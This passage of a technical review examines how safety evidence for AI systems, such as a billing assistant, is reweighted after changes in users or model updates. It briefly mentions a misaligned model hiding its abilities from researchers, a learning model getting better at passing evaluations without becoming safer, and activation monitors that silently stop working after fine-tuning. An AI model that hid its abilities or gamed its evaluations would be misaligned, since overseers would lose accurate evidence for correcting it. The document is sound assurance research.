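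D depends on the new failure rate, which the assessor is trying to estimate. Reznik argues that a rough value of D is enough. Using double the best weight reduces predictive accuracy only slightly, and an assessor can estimate D from how much several earlier studies differed. If the company has extended the assistant to new customers before and the failure rate typically moved from 1.8% to about 2.1%, a weight near 0.5 has some basis. That reasoning fails if small businesses differ from residential customers more than the earlier groups differed from each other.

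A weight that is best for prediction may also be too high for safety. Suppose the new failure rate is exactly 2.5%, so the claim is false. The formula's weight of 0.18 still leaves about 75% confidence in the claim, because all the borrowed evidence comes from a setting where the assistant failed less often. Measures of prediction accuracy count overestimates and underestimates of the failure rate about equally, but a company deciding whether to deploy should worry more about underestimates.

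Some methods use the new data to decide how much weight the old data get. One that Chen and colleagues review mixes a prior based on the old data with a vague one, and belief then shifts towards whichever prior predicted the new data better. In a simplified version for the assistant, the assessor starts by thinking it equally likely that the 300 clean conversations apply fully and that they don't apply at all. If three of the first 50 business conversations fail, belief that the old conversations apply falls from 50% to 11%, which is sensible. If all 50 are clean, it rises to 98%, and confidence in the 2.5% claim exceeds 99%. Yet an assistant with a failure rate of 2.5% would produce 50 clean conversations 28% of the time. The method is good at detecting a large conflict between the old and new data, but it can give the old data nearly full weight after only a small clean sample.

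Drug regulators have had to settle such questions in practice. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a summary of draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, lists factors that should decide how much outside evidence a trial uses, including the evidence's quality and relevance and whether the company specified its method in advance. In the guidance itself, the FDA asks companies to justify how much they rely on outside evidence, and notes that it can help to choose the borrowing method before anyone has seen the results to be borrowed. It also asks them to simulate what would happen if the old and new data conflicted. For the assistant, one result of such a simulation would be the 23% chance of approving an assistant that fails in 2.5% of conversations. The company can then debate whether that chance is acceptable, which is easier than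 debating whether 0.2 is the right weight.

A single weight describes old evidence poorly when only some of it is still fully relevant. Chen and colleagues describe a method that divides patients into groups and weights each group based on how closely the old and new populations overlap. Li and Chen (2026), in *Reusing Statistical Guarantees Under Change*, go further and record which assumptions connect each piece of evidence to the current claim. In their example, engineers audit a simulator's predictions of how long a machine will last, and a new reporting rule lowers the cap on those predictions from 200 to 125. A conversion formula lets the engineers reuse the old audits. If they later withdraw the formula, the converted results lose their support, but any predictions they inspected directly under the new rule still count.

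The evidence about the assistant could be handled the same way. Suppose the company has 300 conversations with residential customers and 40 with businesses. The 300 support the claim about businesses only if both groups raise similar disputes. If that assumption fails, the assessor should drop the 300 and keep the 40 at full weight. Applying a weight of 0.2 to all 340 would still count the irrelevant conversations and would discount the relevant ones. Li and Chen also prove that the current state of a claim isn't enough to determine what to drop, because two sets of evidence can support it equally well today and depend on different assumptions. A company that records only "95% confident" will therefore not know which evidence to withdraw when an assumption fails.

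### Letting evidence fade with time

Sometimes nobody has reported a change, but the assessor suspects that customers and conditions are slowly shifting. Fading handles this by multiplying the weight of all earlier evidence by a retention factor at regular intervals. If experts audit 20 conversations a week and weekly retention is 0.9, the effective sample size each week is 0.9 times the previous week's, plus 20. It settles where the weekly loss equals the weekly gain:

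$$\frac{20}{1-0.9}=200$$

If every audit is clean, confidence in the 2.5% claim settles at 99.4%. When the audits stop, the effective sample size falls by a tenth each week. After five weeks it is 118 and confidence is just above 95%, and a week later it is 106 and confidence is about 93%. Fading is therefore useful because the claim lapses automatically if the company stops auditing, which would not happen with a fixed weight. The six-month validity window in the assistant's claim is a cruder version of the same idea, with a weight of 1 until the deadline and 0 afterwards.

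The choice of retention rate should depend on the amount of auditing. With 20 audits a week and a weekly retention of 0.8, the effective sample size would level off at 100, and confidence would never exceed about 92%, however long the assistant ran without a failure. At the same audit rate, confidence in the claim can reach 95% only if retention is at least 0.83.

Fading old evidence, or reducing its weight over time, can also be the wrong response. Reznik shows that fading doesn't improve predictions after a single, permanent change in setting. New evidence already dilutes the old. If the old results count as 60 conversations, they make up half the evidence after 60 new ones and a tenth after 540. Fading them as well would count the dilution twice. But Reznik notes that if the new setting itself keeps drifting, fading becomes useful again, and recent evidence should then fade too.

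Herd and colleagues allow a similar adjustment for lagging indicators such as incident rates, which change only when new outcome data arrive. Between updates, an assessor may give these indicators less weight so that stale evidence doesn't dominate.

Smooth fading reacts too slowly to a sudden change. Suppose the assistant has had only clean audits when the company takes on a new group of customers and the failure rate jumps to 5%. A week later, 180 of the 200 conversations in the effective sample still date from before the change. The week's 20 audits have a 74% chance of containing at most one serious failure, which would leave confidence in the claim at 96% or higher. The faded estimate of the failure rate averages 5% × (1 − 0.9<sup>w</sup>) after w weeks, and this average passes 2.5% only in the seventh week.

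If an assessor instead sets the old evidence aside on the day the new customers arrive, confidence is only 41% even after 20 clean audits, so the claim immediately counts as unsupported. Fading the old evidence faster could achieve the same result, but then the claim could not be supported even in quiet periods. It is better to fade evidence slowly to allow for unnoticed changes and to cut its weight at once when someone notices a change.

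A company can reduce the weight of its earlier evidence as soon as conditions change only if it notices the change. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* points out that changes in operating conditions are harder to identify than software updates, which have version numbers. Many shifts are also harmless, so a company that discarded its evidence every time an input-drift detector raised an alarm might never accumulate enough to support any claim.

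### Constraining the belief that the new setting is no worse

An assessor may not know how similar two settings are but still have good reason to think the new one is no harder. Regulators already reason this way. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues mention the transport principle that a new system should be "globally at least equivalent" to the old one, and the FDA's test of "substantial equivalence". Neither specifies how much the belief that the new setting is no harder should add to confidence once new evidence arrives.

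The 2026 study tries to calculate it for a self-driving car that has operated in a city through autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. The car and the roads stay the same, but adverse scenarios, such as heavy traffic in poor light, fall from 14% of winter driving to 9% of summer driving. Partly for this reason, the assessor is 90% confident that the chance of failure per scenario is no greater in summer than in winter. As in the earlier single-setting example, the assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the chance of failure is at most one in 10,000, and the claim is that it is at most one in 1,000 in summer. Like the conservative formula, the calculation gives the lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs.

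Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report confidence of 0.844 from 200 failure-free summer scenarios alone. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899. They conclude that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. Beyond that, further winter driving adds very little.

The levelling off occurs because the assessor allows a 10% chance that summer is worse than winter, and no amount of clean winter driving can rule out a hazard that arises only in summer. To reduce that doubt, the company has to drive in summer or find better evidence about how the seasons differ.

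The exact figures are less certain. For 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter ones, the single-setting formula gives 0.83 instead of 0.844, and the paper doesn't explain the difference or prove its theorem. By that formula, reaching 0.899 from summer driving alone would take nearly 700 more scenarios, far more than 120. The study supports the idea that old evidence can replace new evidence up to a limit, but a company shouldn't use the 1,000-to-120 ratio to calculate how much.

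The result also depends on the 90%. A smaller share of adverse scenarios is evidence that summer is easier, but doesn't prove it. Summer might bring fewer wet roads but more cyclists, or a type of glare that no winter test included. The same problem arises with the assistant, because small businesses may have fewer hard disputes than residential customers, but each may involve a longer contract. The company would have to compare how often each kind of dispute occurs and how difficult it is to defend a figure such as 90%. If the evidence suggests that the new conditions are harder, as it does after a price rise that brings more contract disputes, the company can't use the constraint.

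The method also currently requires operation without any failures, so it can't be applied to the assistant. The study keeps the car's software fixed and leaves updates for later work.

### Users who search for failures

All these methods assume that users don't choose requests based on where the assistant fails. That holds for customers with a billing problem, but hostile users word their requests to produce wrong answers, so reweighting doesn't work for them. Reweighting replaces the old frequencies P(x) in the formula for the probability of failure with new ones and keeps everything else. But an attacker looks for a request x that fails and then sends it repeatedly. The frequency of x then depends on whether it fails, so past frequencies don't predict it.

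A very low failure rate offers little protection against an attacker who can send many queries. Suppose ordinary queries fail 0.1% of the time, and an attacker uses a script to send varied queries whose results are independent. After 1,000 attempts, the attacker has a 63% chance of having found at least one failure, and after 3,000, a 95% chance. If the failure is repeatable, the attacker can cause it at will and tell others how.

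The company can't solve this by measuring how often customers use tricks and reweighting again. Zhao points out that attackers respond to defences, so their requests may not match any mix measured beforehand. Once the company blocks the most common trick, its users will look for another, making the measurement out of date.

The other methods don't solve the problem either. A fixed weight of 0.2 makes the assessor less confident, but the estimate still comes from customers who weren't trying to cause failures. Fading accounts for attackers who learn gradually, but a trick posted on a popular forum can spread in a day. The belief that the new setting is no worse than the old one is hard to defend when some users are trying to cause failures.

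Zhao therefore recommends a separate security argument based on adversarial testing and worst-case reasoning. The 2.5% claim would then cover only customers who use the assistant in good faith. A security claim could instead be about effort, for example that a team of experts spent 200 hours trying to extract another customer's data and failed. This evidence also becomes weaker over time, but the cause is improvement in attackers' methods rather than change in the mix of requests.

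Some security claims don't depend on how users behave. If the surrounding software gives the assistant only the signed-in customer's account summary, and the assistant keeps nothing from other conversations, no prompt will make it reveal another customer's account. The company doesn't have to discount that argument when its customers change, but it has to check the argument again whenever the assistant gets access to more data.

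## Deciding which evidence survives a model update

A model update, unlike a change in customers, can change how the assistant answers a given request. Results from the old version support claims about the new one only if the assessor has a reason to think the two behave alike, and the strength of that reason depends on what the update changed.

### What each kind of update threatens

| Update | Evidence most at risk | Evidence more likely to survive |
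|---|---|---|
| Compression | Failure rates close to the limit; results on rare requests | Most ordinary test results; monitors that read the model's internal state |
| Fine-tuning | Test results, especially on refusals; internal monitors | Limits that other software places on data and tools |
| New system prompt | Test results for the whole assistant | Reviews of the model's training data |
| New tools or scaffolding | Claims that the assistant can't do something; estimates of the harm a failure causes | Results for tasks that the new tools don't affect |
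| Successor model | Nearly all results from the old model; internal monitors; checks on the graders | Records of what customers ask; limits on data and tools |
| Learning during use | All test results, by degrees | Results for a saved copy of the tested version |

Compression stores a model's weights less precisely so that the model is cheaper to run. Developers design it to leave the answers nearly unchanged, but *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) cites studies in which it altered models' trustworthiness and robustness. Even a small effect may matter. Testing put the upper bound on the assistant's failure rate at about 2.4%, so if compression might add 0.2 percentage points, the old tests no longer support the claim that the rate is at most 2.5%.

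Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. Duan also cites research in which fine-tuning unintentionally weakened a model's safety training. The company might train the assistant to sound friendlier and find that it is now more willing to discuss someone else's account.

The tests covered the model and the system prompt together, so their results may not hold under a new prompt, even if the weights haven't changed. For example, one added line that discourages unnecessary escalations could make the assistant guess where it used to ask for human help.

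New tools can make failures more serious without making them more frequent. In an example from Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026, *RADE*), an assistant may have permission to draft an explanation of a refund but not to issue the refund without a separate check. If the company removes that restriction, some of the assistant's failures will move money, even if it still fails in 1.8% of disputes.

A successor model puts almost all the earlier evidence in doubt, even if the product keeps its name. Zhao cites research that found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT assessed only months apart. The graders need rechecking too, because their accuracy was measured on the old model's mistakes, and the new model's mistakes may be harder to spot.

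### When a claim of inability lapses

Some safety arguments depend on a model being unable to do something dangerous. Testers can try only certain prompts, tools and amounts of computation, but the claim covers every method a user might find. If someone discovers a better method, the claim can become false even though the weights haven't changed. The 2.5% claim is less exposed to such discoveries because it concerns customers' ordinary conversations, which a new method affects only when customers start using it.

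In a pilot risk report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) argued that the model was unreliable at complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. The evaluation organisation METR agreed, but its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) points out that the published tests did not include very expensive scaffolding, such as software that makes 1,000 attempts at a task and takes a vote. METR thought that elaborate scaffolding might make the model reliable on many software tasks that take an hour or more.

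Simple voting shows how this could happen. Suppose a model gets a task right in 40% of attempts and gives each of two wrong answers in 30%. A single attempt usually fails, but if the model makes 1,000 independent attempts, the right answer will be the most common one more than 99.9% of the time.

METR did not build such a system, so its view is expert judgement rather than a demonstrated result. It also thought success would be weak evidence of danger, because the scaffolding would be costly and impractical, and because hour-long software tasks are far easier than serious sabotage. But the cost is only a temporary obstacle if computation gets cheaper.

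Anthropic's report lists circumstances that would call its conclusion into doubt, including a new method that more than halves Opus 4's failure rate on any of the report's tests of sabotage ability. Any claim that a model can't do something needs a similar condition, along with a record of the methods tried and the computation used on each task. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a new method goes beyond what the testers already ruled out. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a one-year margin for better prompting and scaffolding, which serves the same purpose as such a condition when nobody is tracking new methods closely.

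### Monitors that read a model's internal state

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes while processing a request and flags signs of danger, such as a harmful request or personal data. Developers train the monitor on one version of a model and often keep using it after the model changes. Duan tested whether the monitor still works after such a change.

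The study used two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and four kinds of monitor, which detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan trained each monitor at six depths in each model, using five different samples of the training data, and then froze it. Duan then ran the frozen monitors on nine updated versions of one model and twelve of the other, which gave 2,520 test cells.

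Duan measured monitors by AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a higher score to a random example of what it should detect than to a random harmless one. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Duan counted a drop of at least 0.05 as large and any monitor with an AUC below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Cells | Large drops | Unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression, three kinds | 840 | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
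| Fine-tuning, with the new weights kept in a separate add-on | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuning, with the add-on merged into the model | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuning of a compressed model | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The kind of monitor mattered almost as much. Monitors for personal data had large drops in 57% of cells, compared with 8% for refusal monitors. This may be partly because two of the seven fine-tuning updates retrained how the models handle personal data. But fine-tuning on refusals did little damage to the refusal monitors, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always disable the monitor for it.

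AUC may understate the practical loss. For the harmful-request monitors, AUC fell by a median of 0.024. But with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless requests by mistake, the share of harmful requests caught fell by a median of ten percentage points. Duan does not give this figure for compression alone, so a company that uses a strict threshold should check its monitors after compression as well. It can't rely on alarms to reveal a problem, because a monitor that has stopped working may raise fewer of them, which looks like an improvement in safety.

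Duan could usually repair the damage. New monitors trained on the updated models in 42 cells recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the models still contained the information but represented it differently. A second method needed no labelled examples. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new versions, fitted a mapping from the new internal numbers to the old ones, and gave the mapped numbers to the original monitor. In a separate set of 216 cells, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all 111. When Duan shuffled the pairs of old and new numbers as a check, the monitors got much worse.

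A monitor counted as "repaired" if it recovered half the lost AUC or rose above 0.70. That standard was lenient, and typical results were much better. The personal-data monitors returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. The method requires internal readings from the old model, so the company has to save them before it deletes that version. The company can't use the method on a model it reaches only through a supplier's interface.

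The 2,520 cells amount to fewer than 2,520 independent tests, because they come from two models and a dozen kinds of update, and nearly the same cells failed whether the add-on was separate or merged. Three of the compression methods were available for only one model, and the high-stakes examples were artificial. Duan also built a predictor of which monitors would fail. It ranked them well for unfamiliar kinds of update, but it was only slightly better than simple averages for an unfamiliar model, and a successor would be an unfamiliar model.

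The gap between compression and fine-tuning is large and consistent enough across both models to justify retesting monitors after any fine-tuning. The percentages do not predict the results for a much larger model. A monitor can also still work after compression even if the model's answers have gotten worse.

### Comparing two versions on the same requests

If an update leaves most answers unchanged, the company may be able to reuse its old tests by running both versions on the same requests. Whenever the new version fails, either the old version fails on that request too, or the two versions differ in whether they fail. So

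$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + d$$

where d is the probability that one version fails and the other doesn't.

Suppose that the old version completed 300 conversations without a serious failure. The company then runs both versions on another 300 and finds no difference in failure status. With no events in 300 independent runs, the 95% upper bound on each rate is

$$1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 1.0\%$$

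Each bound has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10%, whether or not the two tests are independent. The new version's failure rate is therefore at most about 2%, with at least 90% confidence.

Comparing the two versions makes little sense if experts have to grade every new answer. If they found no failures in 300 conversations with the new version, that alone would bound its failure rate at 1% with 95% confidence. The comparison saves work only when differences are easier to detect than failures. A program can check whether both versions give exactly the same answer in the same circumstances, and if they do, either both fail or neither does.

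Suppose the company replays 3,000 requests and 95% of the answers are identical. Experts then need to grade only the 150 pairs that differ. If they find no difference in failure status, d is at most 0.1%, and the bound on the new version's failure rate is 1.1%.

The method is less useful when the upper bound on the failure rate is already close to the claimed limit. The assistant's 36 failures in 2,000 conversations give an upper bound of 2.37%, which leaves only 0.13 percentage points for d. Even if failure status never differed within a pair, the company would need about 2,300 paired conversations to support the claim with 90% confidence, and almost 5,000 to reach the required 95%.

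Randomness in the answers can make the comparison useless. Suppose an assistant fails at random in 1.8% of runs. If the company compares the assistant with itself, exactly one of the two runs will fail about 3.5% of the time. The bound would then exceed 5% even though the assistant hasn't changed. The company can turn off the randomness for the test, but the result applies to customers only if they use the same setting.

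Answers that match can also mislead:

- An automated measure of similarity may treat two answers as equivalent when one gives a refund period of 14 days and the other gives 30.
- If the refund policy has changed since the original tests, identical answers may now be wrong in both versions, and the old failure rate is out of date.
- In a replayed conversation, the customer's later messages respond to the old version's answers. Once the new version answers differently, the rest of the recording is unrealistic.
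- Two versions may send the same final message after taking different actions. Zhao warns that an assessment of an AI agent has to include its intermediate actions and side effects, even when the final response looks correct.

The bound also applies only to the mix of requests in the two tests. Thousands of matching answers to ordinary billing questions provide little evidence about whether the new version is easier to trick.

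### When the new version is thought to be better

Companies usually update a system because they expect it to improve, and an assessor may want to count that expectation as evidence. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much the expectation is worth. A typical case is a nuclear plant that replaces a safety system with a new one that does the same job in the same conditions.

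Littlewood and colleagues prove that an assessor who is certain a new system is no worse than the old one can still be too optimistic about it. This can happen when the assessor starts with the same beliefs about the new system's failure rate as about the old one's, then updates them with the new system's test results. The approach seems cautious because it appears to give the new system no credit for being better.

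A simplified example shows why. The assessor thinks it equally likely that the old system fails in 0.1% of runs or in 10%. If the same belief applies to the new system, 100 clean runs almost rule out the 10% rate, and the expected failure rate drops to 0.10%. But perhaps the update helped only if the old system was bad, so the new one fails in 0.1% of runs if the old one did, and in 1% if the old one failed in 10%. The new system is then never worse than the old one, but its expected failure rate after 100 clean runs is 0.36%, more than three times as high. This is because a system that fails in 1% of runs is much more likely to pass the test than one that fails in 10%, but it still fails ten times as often as a good one.

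In one of the paper's examples, the old system has an expected failure rate of about one in 1,000. After 100,000 clean runs of the new system, copying the old belief gives an expected rate of about nine in a million. The worst case consistent with the new system being no worse than the old one is about 26 in a million.

If the assessor is only 90% confident that the new system is no worse, the worst-case expected failure rate after the same 100,000 runs is 114 in a million. Further clean runs cannot bring it below 86 in a million, because the remaining 10% of doubt could apply where the old system was most reliable. A classical test that ignores the old system would need only about 40,000 clean runs to support a limit of 114 in a million with 99% confidence. An expected rate and a confidence limit are different quantities, but the comparison suggests that moderate confidence in an improvement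 may help very little.

Confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one also needs justification. Fixing a known bug or adding an independent safety check may provide it, but installing a more reliable component may not if the component's specification misrepresents what the rest of the system needs. For example, a successor model might word its refund confirmations in a way that the program checking them against account records no longer recognises. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had quantified this confidence. Their formulas require tests without failures, so they cannot be used for the assistant, but the warning against copying an old belief still applies.

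### Updates with certified limits

Developers could restrict an update in advance instead of assessing it afterwards. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of searching for a region of weight values within which a model is certain to keep a stated property, such as a minimum accuracy on its original task.

In the simplest version, each weight has a lower and an upper limit. The method passes these ranges through the network to calculate a bound on the worst result that any weights within them could produce. It widens the ranges as far as it can while the bound still meets the requirement. Developers can then train the model on any data and by any procedure, as long as they reset any weight that leaves its range to the nearest limit.

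The property comes from a finite sample of tests, so the guarantee needs a margin for chance. For a failure rate and 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2N}}$$

where N is the number of test cases. For 2,000 conversations, that is 2.7 percentage points, which is more than the assistant's entire limit of 2.5%. Even a perfect score would not be enough. If the worst failure rate within the region were 1.8%, certification would take more than 30,000 conversations. A formula designed for rare failures would need fewer, but the worst case within the region will usually be higher than the rate of the model that the company tested.

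Model size is a bigger obstacle, because the calculated bounds get looser as networks get deeper and wider, until the early layers can hardly change. The experiments used small image classifiers and simple text classifiers built on language models' outputs. In one image test, only the final layer of an 18-layer network could change after the first task. The method kept useful guarantees in that test, but nothing comparable exists for an assistant based on a large language model.

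Such a certificate would also be narrow. It would cover changes to the weights, for one property and one mix of requests, but not a new prompt, a new tool or a successor with a different design. Even so, the approach could suit specialised models in regulated fields. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mention FDA guidelines that permit planned updates if developers can show in advance that the updates are safe.

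### Extending a conclusion to later models

Anthropic's pilot report takes a less formal approach. It concludes that Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through harmful actions of its own. Reaching this conclusion took six months of analysis and information from hundreds of people, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025). The report includes a scope of applicability, which states the range of models and uses the argument is meant to cover, so that Anthropic does not have to repeat all of this work for every release.

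The scope consists of 13 claims that the argument relies on, each with examples of what would put it in doubt. Some concern the model:

- Anthropic deploys a newly fine-tuned model widely without at least partly repeating its tests of alignment and ability. The exception is a small patch that uses less than 5% of the fine-tuning computation of an already assessed model and that the company doesn't expect to affect alignment.
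- A new model reasons better than Opus 4 by at least as much as leading models improved in three months of early 2025.
- A new model has at least five times as many episodes of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as the previous covered model, or an equivalent increase in pretraining.

Other conditions concern how people use the model. One is that at least 25 technical staff can see what it does in any setting where it could do serious damage.

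Opus 4.1 met the conditions after a lighter set of tests. For six of the 13 claims, Anthropic recorded only that the release changed nothing. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not meet the conditions, because Sonnet was more capable and both models were better at recognising when they were being tested. Anthropic judged that the report would need at least minor revisions to cover them. Both models were already public when the company finished the report, so it excluded two current products from the start. That limits how much work the conditions saved, but it also shows that they were strict enough to exclude some models.

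The scope depends on continuity between models. If successive models have similar designs and amounts of training, experience with one is evidence about the next. Anthropic had already used this reasoning for Opus 4. Its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, had been widely used, and researchers inside and outside the company had spent at least several person-years looking for signs of harmful aims. Sonnet 3.7's behaviour had not changed in any major way between testing and deployment, and problems that appeared in use had generally appeared in tests. Anthropic took this as partial reassurance that its tests of Opus 4 would also be informative.

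Continuity supports claims about ability better than claims about alignment. Anthropic warns that alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning, which is why nearly every new model needs at least a partial audit. But METR thinks a misaligned model might have reasons to hide its abilities, including to mislead researchers about longer-term trends. If models did that, the record of gradual progress would be unreliable evidence.

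The fivefold limit on training also lets small increases add up, because it is measured against the previous covered model. Two successive fourfold increases would both pass, although together they would multiply the amount of training by 16. The limit on reasoning ability is safer because it is always measured against Opus 4.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was low, that the same would be true of other models within the scope, and that Opus 4.1 was one of them. Its judgement about Opus 4.1 relied partly on details that Anthropic removed from the public version, so other readers can't fully check it. METR had no future models to test, so its agreement about them was an assessment of the conditions.

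Anthropic later committed to new reports for all frontier models more capable than Opus 4.5, so it has less need to extend an old one. But its report on Opus 4.6 applies the idea of continuity to the training process. According to METR (2026), the report's first claim is that any model trained under the company's "current standard practices" in the near future is relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent aims. Such a claim can still hold for a new model, but it lapses when the practices change. It therefore needs to describe those practices as exactly as the assistant's claim describes release 12.

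### Models that learn during use

A scope of applicability relies on having separate versions to compare. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers models whose weights change while they serve users. Its example is a coding assistant that learns from the suggestions programmers accept, reject or correct. After six months, the assistant's weights differ from those the evaluators tested.

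This could weaken safety without any attack. Suppose users often object when the assistant refuses a request, and most have legitimate reasons. A model that learns to satisfy users may start to refuse less often, even when their reasons are not legitimate. The article describes evaluations of such a system as having a "half-life" but gives no rate, and the evidence need not decay steadily. A day of unusual requests might change the model much more than a month of routine ones. The scenarios are hypothetical, and according to the article, large-scale learning of this kind had not yet reached frontier models as of January 2026.

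Memory and document retrieval differ because they supply stored text without changing the model's weights. The company can delete a document that causes harm, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. Abbas and colleagues argue that an assistant should learn different things in different ways. It may need to remember a customer's preference by tomorrow and follow a new policy by next week, while keeping the abilities that testers validated last month. For the billing assistant, a new refund policy belongs in the document index, where the company can check and date it.

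The Oxford article suggests keeping a learning model within a measurable distance of its tested state and re-evaluating it automatically if it drifts too far. The article doesn't specify how to measure that distance, but one option could be d, the rate at which one version fails where the other doesn't. If the assistant learned every night, the company would have to compare each morning's version with the one it originally tested, as it should with ordinary releases, so that small losses don't accumulate unnoticed.

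A model that learns from every conversation also learns from its evaluations, so it may get better at passing them without becoming safer. The company can avoid this by testing a frozen copy and keeping the results out of the model's training data. But those results apply to the copy, and the live assistant starts to differ from it as soon as it learns again.

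## Updating confidence from run-time evidence

Once the assessor has decided how much the old evidence still counts, results from operation can raise or lower confidence in the claim. Suppose experts have graded 300 of the assistant's conversations since its last change and found no serious failures, but then find two in the next ten. The assessor could add the two failures to a running count, impose an immediate penalty for them, or enter them into a test designed for continuous checking. The choice greatly affects how alarming the ten conversations look.

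### Adding the results to a count

With a uniform prior, the 300 clean conversations give 99.95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2.5%. The ten new conversations include two failures, bringing the total to two in 310 and lowering confidence to 98.5%. The expected failure rate rises from 0.3% to 1.0%, which is still well below 2.5%.

A Bayesian count gives the same result whether the two failures came first or last. That is correct if nothing has changed, but if the assistant has just become worse, its long clean record keeps the estimated failure rate too low. If the true rate jumped to 5%, experts would have to grade about 260 more conversations, and find about 13 failures, before the expected rate passed 2.5%. Giving old evidence less weight shortens this delay, but it also lowers confidence when nothing is wrong.

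The two failures in these ten conversations could be a sign of change. An assistant that fails in exactly 2.5% of conversations would fail at least twice in a given set of ten only about 2.5% of the time. But if experts grade 200 conversations a week, they grade 20 sets of ten, and at that rate a set with two or more failures would turn up about every other week. The two failures are therefore much weaker evidence of change if the assessor picked these ten conversations because of them.

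### Penalising violations at once

Herd and Heinemann propose a rule that reacts faster. It uses subjective logic, which splits opinion on a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, with the three adding up to one. For r successes and s violations, they are

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

The 2 is a conventional starting weight that makes uncertainty 100% when there is no evidence. The 300 clean conversations give 99.3% belief, no disbelief and 0.7% uncertainty. The window of ten, taken alone, gives 66.7% belief, 16.7% disbelief and 16.7% uncertainty.

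The rule combines them in two steps. The first, cumulative fusion, amounts here to adding the counts, which gives a belief of 308/312, or 98.7%. The second applies a "refuting challenger", an operator that Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments*, devised to represent the effect of defeaters. It moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the evidence of violations and leaves uncertainty unchanged. In the simplest rule of this kind, the share of belief that moves equals the window's disbelief, which is one-sixth:

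$$b'=\frac{308}{312}\left(1-\frac{1}{6}\right)\approx 0.823$$

Belief falls to 82% and disbelief rises to 17%. Another proportional formula would give somewhat different figures. If all ten conversations had been clean, belief would have risen only from 99.34% to 99.36%. Confidence therefore grows slowly but drops at once, as Herd and Heinemann intended.

Moving belief to disbelief after a violation treats the violation as evidence that the claim is false. When the evidence for a claim is only old, Herd and Heinemann suggest raising uncertainty instead, which suits a claim that has lost its support but hasn't been shown to be false.

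The fusion step also assumes that the two bodies of evidence don't overlap. When they do overlap, *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) recommends an averaging operator. If experts and an automated grader both reviewed the same 300 clean conversations, cumulative fusion would count them as 600 and halve the uncertainty, while averaging would leave it unchanged.

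### Whether the penalty is fair

The 2.5% claim allows for some serious failures, but the rule penalises each one. An assistant that fails in 1.8% of conversations satisfies the claim, yet about one in six of its ten-conversation windows would contain a failure. If the assistant started with 300 clean conversations and then failed at the 1.8% rate, the average belief in the claim under this rule would fall to about 44% after 1,000 more conversations and 27% after 2,000. A Bayesian count would typically put confidence in the claim above 99% after the first 1,000.

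Belief keeps falling because recovery slows as evidence accumulates, while the penalty for a violation stays the same size. After the two failures in the example, belief and disbelief are the same as if the assistant had failed about 53 times in 310 conversations. Returning belief to 95% would take almost 800 consecutive clean conversations.

The result also depends on how the assessor groups the data. Suppose experts grade another 100 conversations after the first 300 and find two failures. If the assessor treats the 100 as a single window, belief ends at 97%. With windows of ten, it ends at 86% if both failures are in the first window and 83% if both are in the last. Some sensitivity to recent failures is useful, but an assessor could raise the final belief simply by choosing a longer window.

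The penalty is too small for a claim that permits no violations. One confirmed disclosure disproves the claim that the assistant never discloses another customer's account, but one violation in a window of ten, after 300 clean conversations, would leave belief in that claim at about 91%.

The company can reduce the unfairness by defining a violation as a result that would be unlikely if the claim were true, such as reaching the earlier threshold of ten serious failures in a weekly sample of 200. An assistant with a failure rate of 1.8% would reach that threshold in fewer than one week in 200. The assessor can then investigate when belief drops, and use the count to judge whether the claim is still true. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that their rule favours a quick response over an exact Bayesian result.

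Diemert's alternative, Certus, lets assessors express belief in phrases such as "very high" and make it depend on an indicator's value. An assessor could decide in advance that belief in the claim is very high while the weekly count stays below ten and low otherwise. This avoids the arithmetic that makes belief collapse, but the assessor still has to justify the chosen levels.

### The cone-detection simulation

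Herd and Heinemann tested their rule on software that detects traffic cones for a car approaching roadworks. Before deployment, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.7%. They turned these counts into an opinion and added uncertainty by hand because the test data might have been poor. They then ran the detector in a driving simulator. A video frame counted as a violation if the detector missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. Each window contained ten frames.

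In one scene, belief in the claim dropped when the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them, and then recovered slowly. In a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty shrank. A short night-time drive left more uncertainty because it produced little evidence. The rule worked as designed in these scenarios, but Herd and Heinemann did not test whether a fall in belief predicted danger or whether the rule led to better decisions than a simpler alarm.

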